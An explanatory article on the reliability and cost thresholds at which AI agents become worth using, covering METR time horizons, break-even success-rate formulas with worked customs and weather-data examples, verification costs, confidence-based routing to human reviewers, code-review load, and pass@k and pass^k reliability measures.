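# When AI tasks become practical: the reliability and cost thresholds, how they are measured and how they move

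## What is the difference between a task AI can do and a task it is worth using for?

In the weakest sense, an AI system can do a task if it sometimes gets the task right. It is worth using only when it produces correct results often enough and cheaply enough to beat the alternative, which might be a paid professional, ordinary software or leaving the job undone. The combination of reliability and cost at which AI becomes the better choice is the feasibility threshold for that task. The threshold varies between tasks, and between users for the same task.

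Email is an everyday example. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, asked why people still wrote their own emails when language models (the systems behind chatbots) could draft a reasonable one faster than the quickest human writer. The main obstacle was context. Someone answering a message about a job knows whether they want the job and when they are free, but the model doesn't have that information. A follow-up to last week's conversation depends on what two people said in person, which nobody recorded. People therefore still did most of the work, even though emails are quick and easy to write.

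### Agents, tokens and human working time

Much of the argument about usable AI now concerns agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal. For example, it might open a file, write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. The software that supplies the tools and manages the loop is called the scaffold. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, keeps a running record of test results called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each score in it is for a model with a particular scaffold, and the same model may score differently with another.

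Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers usually charge for each token the model reads or writes, so every pass through an agent's loop adds to the bill. The cost of running a model is called the inference cost, as distinct from the cost of training it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how its staff use coding agents, the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day in October, and a 90th-percentile researcher's came to $23,000. By comparison, a programmer paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI calculated the agent figures at the list prices it charges customers, which may differ from its own computing costs, but an outside firm paying list price would pay as much for the same use.

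Researchers often compare the difficulty of different kinds of tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its test tasks under roughly the same instructions as the agents. It then averages the times of those who succeed. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a skilled person about two hours, and agents that succeed typically finish several times faster. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

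The time people take to complete a task is a rough measure. METR's timed workers start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is very small and drawn from METR's own peers. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

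William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks get fairly steadily harder for AI as the time they take people increases, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. So human time predicts quite well that an agent will have more trouble with a ten-hour task than a ten-minute one, but it is a poor guide to whether a five-minute or a twenty-five-minute task will be harder.

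### Capability, reliability and cost

Whether AI is practical for a task depends on what the system can do, how often it succeeds, and how much each result costs, including checking.

AI's capability varies a great deal with the kind of work, even among tasks of similar length. OpenAI estimates that agents in its laboratory succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% of those that involved launching a run, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. AI can also fail often at short tasks. In 2025 Epoch AI pointed to OSWorld, a test of simple computer chores that took people a median of about 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40% of them, while people completed roughly 73%. In the same period, METR was finding that AI succeeded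 about half the time on software tasks that took people an hour.

The reliability a task needs depends on the consequences of failure, so there may be no single figure that is right in general. Epoch AI suggests that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or higher, with self-driving cars as the classic case, but says the right general figure is unclear.

Cost is the easiest quantity to undercount because the inference bill is only part of it. Someone also has to check the result, and that can cost more than the inference. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in OpenAI's laboratory, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Even tasks recorded as successes may take up people's time. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed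 at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Test tasks mostly hide this expense because a program scores them automatically. In an ordinary workplace, people may not agree on whether the job was done well, as Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

METR has tried to compare AI and human work in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a 2026 experiment in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further one-percent speedup took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour, though it stressed how uncertain that estimate was. Each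 AI run could spend up to $10,000. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an AI and a person buy the same improvement, and its estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. The AI is the better buy only below that budget, so the stronger agents could do some of this work but were worth using for only a small amount of it.

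### One two-hour task, three users

Suppose the task is to write a program that merges ten years of weather readings into one clean table. The readings sit in several hundred files with inconsistent column names and mixed units. A programmer who has never seen them needs two hours, which at METR's assumed rate comes to $300. An agent costs $5 a run and gets this particular task right in half of its runs. (Apart from the hourly rate, the figures are invented for illustration.)

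A climate researcher reviews everything the agent produces. She knows the weather stations, so in 15 minutes she can check the table against readings she trusts. She saves an hour and 45 minutes when the agent is right, but when it is wrong she loses the 15 minutes and writes the program herself. On average, $5 saves her 45 minutes, worth about $112 at the same hourly rate. This assumes that her check catches every error and stays quick. If it took an hour, she would save no time on average. The next section gives the general break-even point.

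A firm that cleaned weather data for insurers and sent the agent's tables out unread would have no checking cost, but every failure would reach a customer. If a wrong table cost the firm $1,000 on average in refunds and repairs, a 50% success rate would mean an average of $500 of damage per job. A programmer would cost $300 and would be the better choice even with occasional mistakes. Witkin complains that METR's test tasks rarely punish errors, which matters here because the firm's decision depends almost entirely on how much errors cost it.

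The hobbyist has a weather station in the garden and a few dollars to spend. He was never going to pay a programmer $300, so his alternative is to leave the files in a folder. A badly wrong table will probably show up as a ridiculous graph, and if it doesn't, little harm follows. An even chance of success for $5 suits him well. Subscriptions can bring strong models within his reach: the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI on the availability of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, for $20 a month. (The blogger also finds that model bad at working out what the user wanted, which is a nuisance for someone who isn't sure how to specify the job.)

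Replace the agent with one that succeeds in 98% of runs and costs $60 a run, and the answers change.

| User | What a failure costs | 50% success, $5 a run | 98% success, $60 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who checks every result | 15 minutes | Worth using | Worth using |
| Firm that ships results unchecked | $1,000 | Not worth using | Worth using |
| Hobbyist with a few dollars | Almost nothing | Worth using | Too expensive |

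The firm's expected damage falls to $20 a job, so it should switch to the more expensive agent at once. The hobbyist can't afford that agent, though it is better in every respect except cost. An announcement that AI "can now do" two-hour coding tasks would be good news for some of these people and irrelevant to others, and none of them could tell from the announcement alone whether it applied to them.

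### Two meanings of a 50% success rate

The example assumed a fixed success rate for an agent repeating one task. Published figures usually cover many different tasks, and the most common summary is the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent can be expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly even odds of completing a two-hour task similar to those in the test.

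An agent can reach a 50% success rate in very different ways. Suppose it attempts ten tasks ten times each and succeeds in 50 of the 100 runs. It may have succeeded five times on every task, which means it can do all ten but none consistently. Or it may have succeeded every time on five tasks and never on the other five, which means it can do only half the tasks but does those consistently.

METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR put this agent's 50% time horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure is out of date because METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks. Lee, writing in April 2026, gives three hours for the same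 model.

Succeeding "every time" in testing can also mislead, because METR normally runs each task six times, and an AI with a true success rate of 90% on a task would succeed in all six runs slightly more than half the time. Six successes are encouraging for the researcher, but they are weak evidence that the AI meets the success rate the firm wants, which is something like 98%.

The two patterns call for different responses. If every task has a 50% chance of success, a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, so anyone who can easily check the result should rerun the agent after a failure. But every result needs review before it ships. If half the tasks always work and the rest never do, rerunning a failed task wastes money, and it is more useful to learn to identify the reliable tasks beforehand. If the firm can do that, it could send those tasks to the agent and the others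 to its programmers.

METR's split into thirds is closer to the second pattern. If tasks in the variable third succeed in half of their runs, the overall success rate is 50%. A task that failed on its first run would succeed on its second only about 17% of the time, while a task that succeeded once would succeed again about 83% of the time. If every run were an independent coin flip, both figures would be 50%. With an agent like this, a user can learn a good deal about the next run of a task from one trial, and will probably gain more from sorting tasks than from repeatedly retrying failed ones.

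Users' choices about which tasks to delegate also affect published success rates. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ...* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn which tasks the agent can handle and stop giving it the others, its success rate will rise even if the model doesn't change.

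## How reliable must an AI be before using it pays?

The success rate an AI needs on a task can be calculated from four costs. Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, c the cost of one attempt by the AI, k the cost of checking the result, and L the loss when a wrong result goes out unnoticed. Let p be the AI's success rate over many such tasks. The break-even success rate is the value of p at which using the AI costs the same as having a person do the work.

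Take customs declarations, with invented prices. A broker charges $200 to prepare one, and an agent's attempt costs $10. A clerk can check the agent's declaration against the shipping papers for $20. If a wrong declaration gets through, fines and delays cost the importer $20,000 on average.

### Deriving the break-even rate

Suppose the clerk checks every declaration and catches every mistake, and the broker redoes the failures from scratch. Each declaration costs c + k for the attempt and the check, plus h whenever the agent fails. The AI is cheaper than the broker when

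c + k + (1 − p)h < h

Subtracting h from both sides leaves c + k < p·h, or

p > (c + k)/h

For the declarations, the break-even success rate is $30 divided by $200, or 15%. An agent that failed on four out of five declarations would still save the importer an average of $10 per declaration, because each failure wastes only $30. The climate researcher with the weather data breaks even at about 14%, since the agent costs $5 and her 15-minute check about $38, compared with $300 for writing the program herself. If the check took an hour, her break-even rate would rise to 52%, slightly above her agent's 50% success rate.

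Without the clerk, the importer saves $20 a declaration but pays L for every failure instead of h. The AI is then cheaper when c + (1 − p)L < h, or

p > 1 − (h − c)/L

The importer can now tolerate failures in only 0.95% of declarations, so the agent needs a success rate of at least 99.05%. People often claim that AI needs three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) before it can work unsupervised. That would be right for a $200 task and a $10 attempt if an unnoticed failure cost between $190,000 and $19 million.

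Most real checks catch some mistakes and miss others. Let d be the share of failures that the check catches. A failure that the clerk catches costs h, because the broker redoes the work, and one that the clerk misses costs L. An average failure therefore costs d·h + (1 − d)·L, and the AI is cheaper than the broker when

c + k + (1 − p)(d·h + (1 − d)·L) < h

which rearranges to

1 − p < (h − c − k)/(d·h + (1 − d)·L)

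If the clerk catches 95% of mistakes, an average failure costs $190 + $1,000 = $1,190. Before any failures, the agent and the clerk cost $170 less than the broker, so the agent can fail on up to 170/1,190, or 14.3%, of declarations, which means it needs a success rate of about 86%.

Most of the $1,190 comes from the one failure in twenty that the clerk misses, so a slightly better or worse check changes the threshold a lot.

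| Share of failures the clerk catches | Average cost of a failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | 15% |
| 99% | $398 | 57% |
| 95% | $1,190 | 86% |
| 90% | $2,180 | 92% |
| 50% | $10,100 | 98.3% |
| 0% | $20,000 | 99.15% |

The last figure is slightly worse than having no check, because the importer pays the clerk $20 for nothing. If the clerk misses one mistake in a hundred, the required success rate rises from 15% to 57%. When failures are expensive, anyone who assumes that reviewers catch every mistake will badly underestimate the reliability they need.

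Once the agent is cheaper than the broker, the importer still has to decide whether to keep the clerk. The check costs k every time. When the agent fails (probability 1 − p) and the clerk notices (probability d), the check replaces a loss of L with a cost of h. It is therefore worth keeping while k < (1 − p)·d·(L − h). With these prices, that holds until the agent succeeds about 99.89% of the time. At 99.05%, the threshold for unchecked use, the agent alone costs $200 a declaration, the same as the broker, but the agent with the clerk costs about $41, so reaching that threshold is a poor reason to stop checking.

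### When people make mistakes too

These formulas assume that the broker never errs and that the clerk never rejects a correct declaration. Real brokers do err, which lowers the success rate the AI needs. Suppose the broker gets 1% of declarations wrong and nobody checks her work. Each declaration then costs $400, her fee plus 1% of $20,000. In general, if a person errs at a rate e, the threshold for an unchecked AI falls by e, in this case from 99.05% to 98.05%. If a clerk catches 95% of the AI's mistakes, the AI needs to succeed only about 73% of the time, including the effect of the broker's own errors when she redoes the AI's failures.

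In that last comparison, the clerk checks the agent's declarations but not the broker's. If the clerk already checks the broker's too, the importer pays the clerk either way, and the agent needs a success rate of about 83%, assuming that redone declarations are always right. A firm that already reviews its staff's work should therefore expect a higher threshold than one that doesn't.

False alarms matter much less in this example, because redoing a correct declaration costs $200, while missing a mistake costs $20,000. If the clerk wrongly rejected 10% of the correct declarations and the broker redid them, the break-even rate would rise from about 86% to about 87%. Where mistakes cost little, an overcautious reviewer can easily waste more money on needless rework than they save by catching mistakes.

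The timing of the check matters too. If the agent has already filed the declaration, the clerk may discover the mistake too late to avoid the fine, so some of the failures the clerk catches will still cost L.

### The value of a success

The hobbyist with the garden weather station was never going to pay a professional, so h is the wrong comparison for him. A formula from Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, covers his case. They start from the value of a success, v, and subtract the expected cost of failure, the time that the task takes and the nuisance of switching between programs. If the nuisance is negligible and all the other costs are in dollars, delegating the task is worthwhile when

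p > (L + c + k)/(v + L)

If a clean table is worth $20 to the hobbyist, a bad one does no harm, and each attempt costs $5, he breaks even when the AI succeeds 25% of the time.

Alpay and Alpay also derive what they call the agency threshold, which compares an agent that does the task with a chatbot that helps the user do it. The agent is the better choice if its reliability exceeds the chatbot's by at least the extra cost of using it, in time and nuisance, divided by the average cost of a failure. If the agent takes up an extra $10 of someone's time and a failure costs $1,000, the agent must be at least one percentage point more reliable. If a failure costs $20,000, 0.05 points is enough.

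From this they conclude that agents are the better choice when failure is costly. This assumes that a failure costs the same with either system, which seems doubtful because a chatbot's user usually reads the answer before acting on it, while an agent may act on its own mistake. The agency threshold also does not show whether either system is good enough to replace a person, since both could be worse than the broker.

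### Work that nobody can afford to check

The formulas so far treat k as an ordinary expense, but some tasks have no affordable check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds its theory around this problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The paper sets two conditions for automating a task safely. The AI must cost less than the human wage, and verifying the outcome must cost less than the verification budget, the most anyone will pay for assurance that the result is right. These conditions divide work into four zones.

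| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of verification is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether a result is right, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns about a compiler error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was sound. Experience helps because an expert can often foresee a bad outcome without waiting for it. But experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive even as it gets quicker. They think the cost of verification explains why the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which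 users can judge in seconds.

Their two conditions don't include the agent's success rate, p, but a higher rate can justify spending more on a check. With a perfect check, the importer comes out ahead as long as the cost of the check, k, satisfies k < p·h − c. The check can cost up to $90 if the agent succeeds half the time and up to $170 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

The runaway risk zone contains tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will automate many of these tasks anyway, because other people bear part of the cost of failures. Suppose a wrong declaration costs the importer $1,000 and everyone else $19,000. The importer will find an unchecked agent worthwhile at a success rate of 81%, but the agent would need 99.05% to be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted. Strict liability would close this gap by making the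 importer pay the full $20,000, which is why Catalini and colleagues recommend liability and insurance rules.

Firms may also try to avoid the cost of human checking by having one AI check another. Suppose an automated check costs $1 and catches 80% of mistakes. The agent then needs a success rate of about 95.5% to be worth using, compared with 86% when a clerk charges $20 and catches 95%. An agent with a success rate between those two figures is therefore worth using with the clerk but not with the automated check. Catalini and colleagues expect automated checks to miss many mistakes, because two systems with similar designs and training are likely to share blind spots. They assume this effect is large but don't measure it, so their model can't be used to determine how good an automated check would be in a given case.

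They also expect human checkers to become scarcer. A broker learns to spot bad declarations by preparing hundreds of them, so a firm that gives all its junior work to an agent will train fewer future checkers. Practice on simulated cases could replace some of that experience, but someone would have to pay for it.

### Knowing which results are wrong

So far the clerk has checked either everything or nothing. An importer who could tell which declarations were likely to be wrong would need a person to check only those. Suppose an agent gets 80 out of 100 declarations right, and a warning signal flags 25, including all 20 wrong ones. The broker redoes those 25, and the average cost per declaration is $60, with $10 for the agent and $50 for the broker. If the importer picked 25 at random instead, the broker would fix only 5 of the mistakes on average, and the other 15 would raise the average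 cost to $3,060. The agent's success rate is the same in both cases, but the agent is worth using only with the warning signal.

The threshold therefore applies to any group of results that a user can tell apart from the rest. Once the agent has produced a declaration, sending it out unread makes sense if the chance of a mistake multiplied by $20,000 is less than the $200 cost of having the broker do it, so the declaration must be more than 99% likely to be right. An agent with a mediocre average may still produce many results that meet this standard. METR's GPT-5 agent may be an example, since it succeeded in every run on a third of the tasks.

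In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can support this kind of sorting. They all work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and other businesses. They propose a formal test to run before deploying an agent, and the company would benefit if customers decided they needed one. The method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), starts from a target for the combined reliability of the agent and its human reviewers. The tester looks for the cheapest rule for involving a person that meets the target on one set of cases, then tests that rule, unchanged, on new cases.

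They applied it to audits of patient records. In one scenario, the agent had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the patient's baseline level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail), the time of the scan and the later creatinine results, check whether the patient was on long-term dialysis, and then apply the clinical criteria. The agent answered yes, no, not enough data or medically ambiguous, and gave its confidence as a percentage. Sixteen agent systems each attempted 750 cases, which made 12,000 runs.

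The rule for involving a person was a cut-off on the agent's stated confidence. Verdicts at or above the cut-off went through automatically, and the rest went to a clinician. If a share s of the verdicts goes through automatically, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

s × (success rate on accepted cases) + (1 − s) × (clinicians' success rate on the others)

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to find, for each system, the cut-off that sent the fewest cases to clinicians while beating the target of 76% correct by at least five points. They then applied the same cut-off to the other 375 cases. A system passed only if these results showed with 95% confidence that it was at least 76% reliable. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the cut-offs passed with the five-point margin and only 46% passed without it, because a cut-off that just reaches the target on one set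 of cases often falls short on the next.

On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, with 72.8% and 72.5% of verdicts correct. To pass, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of the new cases (147) to a clinician, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6% (111). Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. When one correct and one wrong verdict were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Confidence unrelated to accuracy would score 50%. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated correct verdicts from wrong ones, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

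Some results depended on how finely the agents graded their confidence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no cut-off met the requirement unless every case went to a clinician. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen was better at ranking its verdicts. Yet Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to clinicians and MiniMax only 33.9%, because the nearest cut-off available for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of its cases to clinicians and got an estimated 76.2% right with their help, but it failed the test because 375 cases were too few to confirm a result so close to the target.

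No clinicians actually reviewed the cases that the agents passed on. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of them right. Sonnet 5 would still have passed if the true figure were about 68%, but GPT-5.4 needed about 81%. Clinicians might well do worse than 90%, since they get the cases the agent found hardest. The assumption also largely determines the results for higher targets. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to clinicians. The margin raises that target to 90%, which is exactly the clinicians' assumed success rate, so agents that get less than 90% of their own cases right can keep almost none of them.

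A target of 76% is also lower than the 90% that clinicians would reach, by the same assumption, if they did every audit themselves. Whether the lower reliability is acceptable depends on the cost of a wrong audit, which the target doesn't take into account. Suppose an agent's audit costs $10 and a clinician's costs $200, as with the declarations. Clinicians working alone would get 10% of audits wrong. With Sonnet 5 doing the first pass, an audit would cost about $69 and 14.4% would be wrong, so the saving is worth the extra mistakes only if a wrong audit costs less than about $3,000. With GPT-5.4, an audit would cost about $88 and 17.2% would be wrong, so the limit is about $1,550. The limit for Sonnet 5 is nearly twice as high, although the two agents are almost equally accurate.

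Organisations can also use their own records to decide which cases need a person. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) propose passing a decision to a person when the situation is rare in the records, when past cases went in many different directions from there, or when a lot of money is at stake. They add up the cost of the automated steps, the extra cost of each step that a person handles and a penalty for each automated mistake. A rule that sends fewer decisions to people saves staff time but incurs more penalties.

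Pal and Bhattacharya tried this on a multinational company's purchasing records, which covered 251,734 cases. When they classified decisions by details such as the amount of money involved, 12.5% of the decisions were still of a kind that had occurred fewer than 1,000 times. They then built a simple simulated agent that always chose the most common next step. The share of past cases that had taken that step predicted the agent's accuracy on later cases to within 3.4 percentage points on average. However, they counted a choice as correct if it matched what actually happened next, so the agent got credit for repeating the company's mistakes. The test is also weak evidence of how well the method would work for agents built on language models, which can fail in ways that past records don't reveal.

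### Whether review becomes the bottleneck

When AI makes work cheaper to produce, people produce more of it, and someone has to check the extra output. Software offers the best evidence so far because companies keep detailed records of both the output and the checking. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

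They reached the target only in the tenth month, when merged pull requests per engineer were about 2.3 times their early 2025 level. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped largely by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented less, leaving written comments on about 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

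Where humans still reviewed code, review slowed work down. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. But review limited the company's total output less than the study's title might suggest, because the company was willing to review less.

Having a person review code can easily cost more than having an AI write it. In April 2026, the company spent an average of $856 per developer on its main AI coding tool, and the average developer submitted about 44 pull requests. That is roughly $19 per pull request. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for a skilled programmer, $19 pays for less than eight minutes of review.

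In terms of the break-even formula, the company cut the cost of checking, k, and accepted a new and unknown catch rate, d. He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered and found none. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in a few years, and L may be largest for those kinds of failure.

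The company was also an unusually favourable place for the experiment, because it set no limit on AI spending and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the study can't establish the exact size of the effect. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised a developer's output, measured in pull requests, by a factor of about 1.5, though the number of pull requests may not reflect the value of the work.

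*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests that other developers are making a similar trade. Its interviews indicate that a growing volume of pull requests may push developers towards AI review, although the correlations in its survey can't establish the cause. AI reviews also create work, since 89% of developers said they checked whether the AI's comments were valid. Only a quarter used AI to choose which changes within a pull request to focus on, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

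## How is an AI system's reliability measured?

A tester has to run the same task more than once to measure reliability. A single run through a set of tasks gives an average success rate, but does not show whether the failed tasks would have worked on another attempt. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) therefore uses "reliability" only for repeated attempts under fixed conditions.

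### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures summarise repeated runs. The chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k (read "pass hat k"). Both are averages over a set of tasks. If p is the agent's success rate on one particular task, then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

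Both measures equal the ordinary success rate for a single attempt, and the difference between them grows with k. Two agents might each succeed in 90% of runs overall.

| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The first agent scores higher on pass@8 but much lower on pass^8. Researchers who test code-writing models use pass@k because they can run tests to find which of the eight attempts works. A customer who phones an airline gets only one attempt, and the airline wants the next customer with the same request to get the same result.

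*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for that kind of work. In the benchmark, an agent plays a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if the shop's database ends up showing only the right return and the agent has told her both amounts. Repeat runs use the same request and database, but the conversation differs.

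OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded in 61.2% of single attempts at the shop's tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. That was still far higher than the roughly 2% (0.612^8) expected if every task had the same odds of success. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks, as METR's GPT-5 agent did on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours.

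Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 7 successes in 10 runs, pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, and pass@3 is 99%. Cubing the observed 70% success rate would give 34% for pass^3, but that method overestimates on average.

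The gap between pass@k and pass^k persists in newer models. *LOGIGEN* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, a successor with an added telecoms domain, and reports that its success rate on the shop tasks fell from 81.6% on one run to 56.1% on all four runs. If the model had had the same chance of success on every task, the four-run figure would have been 44%. In telecoms, its pass@k came close to 100%. Researchers still commonly stop at four runs, as *Rollout-Time Intervention* (October 2026) does in reporting both measures. Four runs are enough to expose a model that fails one time in five. But an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 96%, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has 99.6%, a difference too small to detect on a small benchmark.

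### Four dimensions of reliability

People who rely on an AI agent want to know whether it succeeds, whether it copes with a reworded request, whether it can tell when it has failed, and how much damage it does when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took these concerns from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and turned them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, in four groups.

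| Dimension | What the tester does | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeats each task five times | Four measures of how similar the runs are in outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, and resources used |
| Robustness | Makes tools fail, renames data fields and changes date formats, or rewords the instructions | Three ratios, each the success rate under the change divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |
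| Predictability | Asks the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 | Three measures of how well its confidence matches its results |
| Safety | Has a language model read the record of each run for broken rules | The share of tasks with no violation, and how mild the violations are when they happen |

For outcome consistency, the score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. No successes also give 1, because a system that fails every run is perfectly consistent.

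Predictability covers two skills, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher on the answers it gets right, which the hospital audits in the previous section relied on. An agent that states 70% confidence for every answer is well calibrated if it succeeds 70% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. The third measure, the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so it reflects both skills.

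Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They leave safety out because a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed when averaged with many harmless runs.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Where the models allowed it, the researchers turned off the randomness in word selection, so the models may have been more consistent in these tests than they would be for users with ordinary settings.

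Their main finding is that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy (the average success rate). Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration got noticeably better in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Most models handled tool failures well, but several did much worse on GAIA questions reworded with typos and abbreviations. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

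Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but the size of the gap depends on the scale used. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69 for the least reliable agent, and 74.6% and 0.87 for the most reliable. The second agent's accuracy is more than four times as high, while its reliability is only about a quarter higher. The gap is much smaller when comparing how far each agent falls short of a perfect score, because the second agent's failure rate is 70% lower and its shortfall in reliability is 58% lower. This compares two agents and isn't a trend over time, but the same problem affects any chart that sets a percentage beside a composite score.

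Robustness makes up a third of the composite but has little room to rise, because every agent on the tracker already scores at least 0.84 on it. The Brier score tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.76, and one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.91, though neither agent's stated confidence helps identify which answers are wrong. Consistent failure also counts as consistency, so the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 66.5% accuracy scores 0.69. The separate measures are more informative than the total, and the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA is probably the most useful result for anyone deciding which outputs to check.

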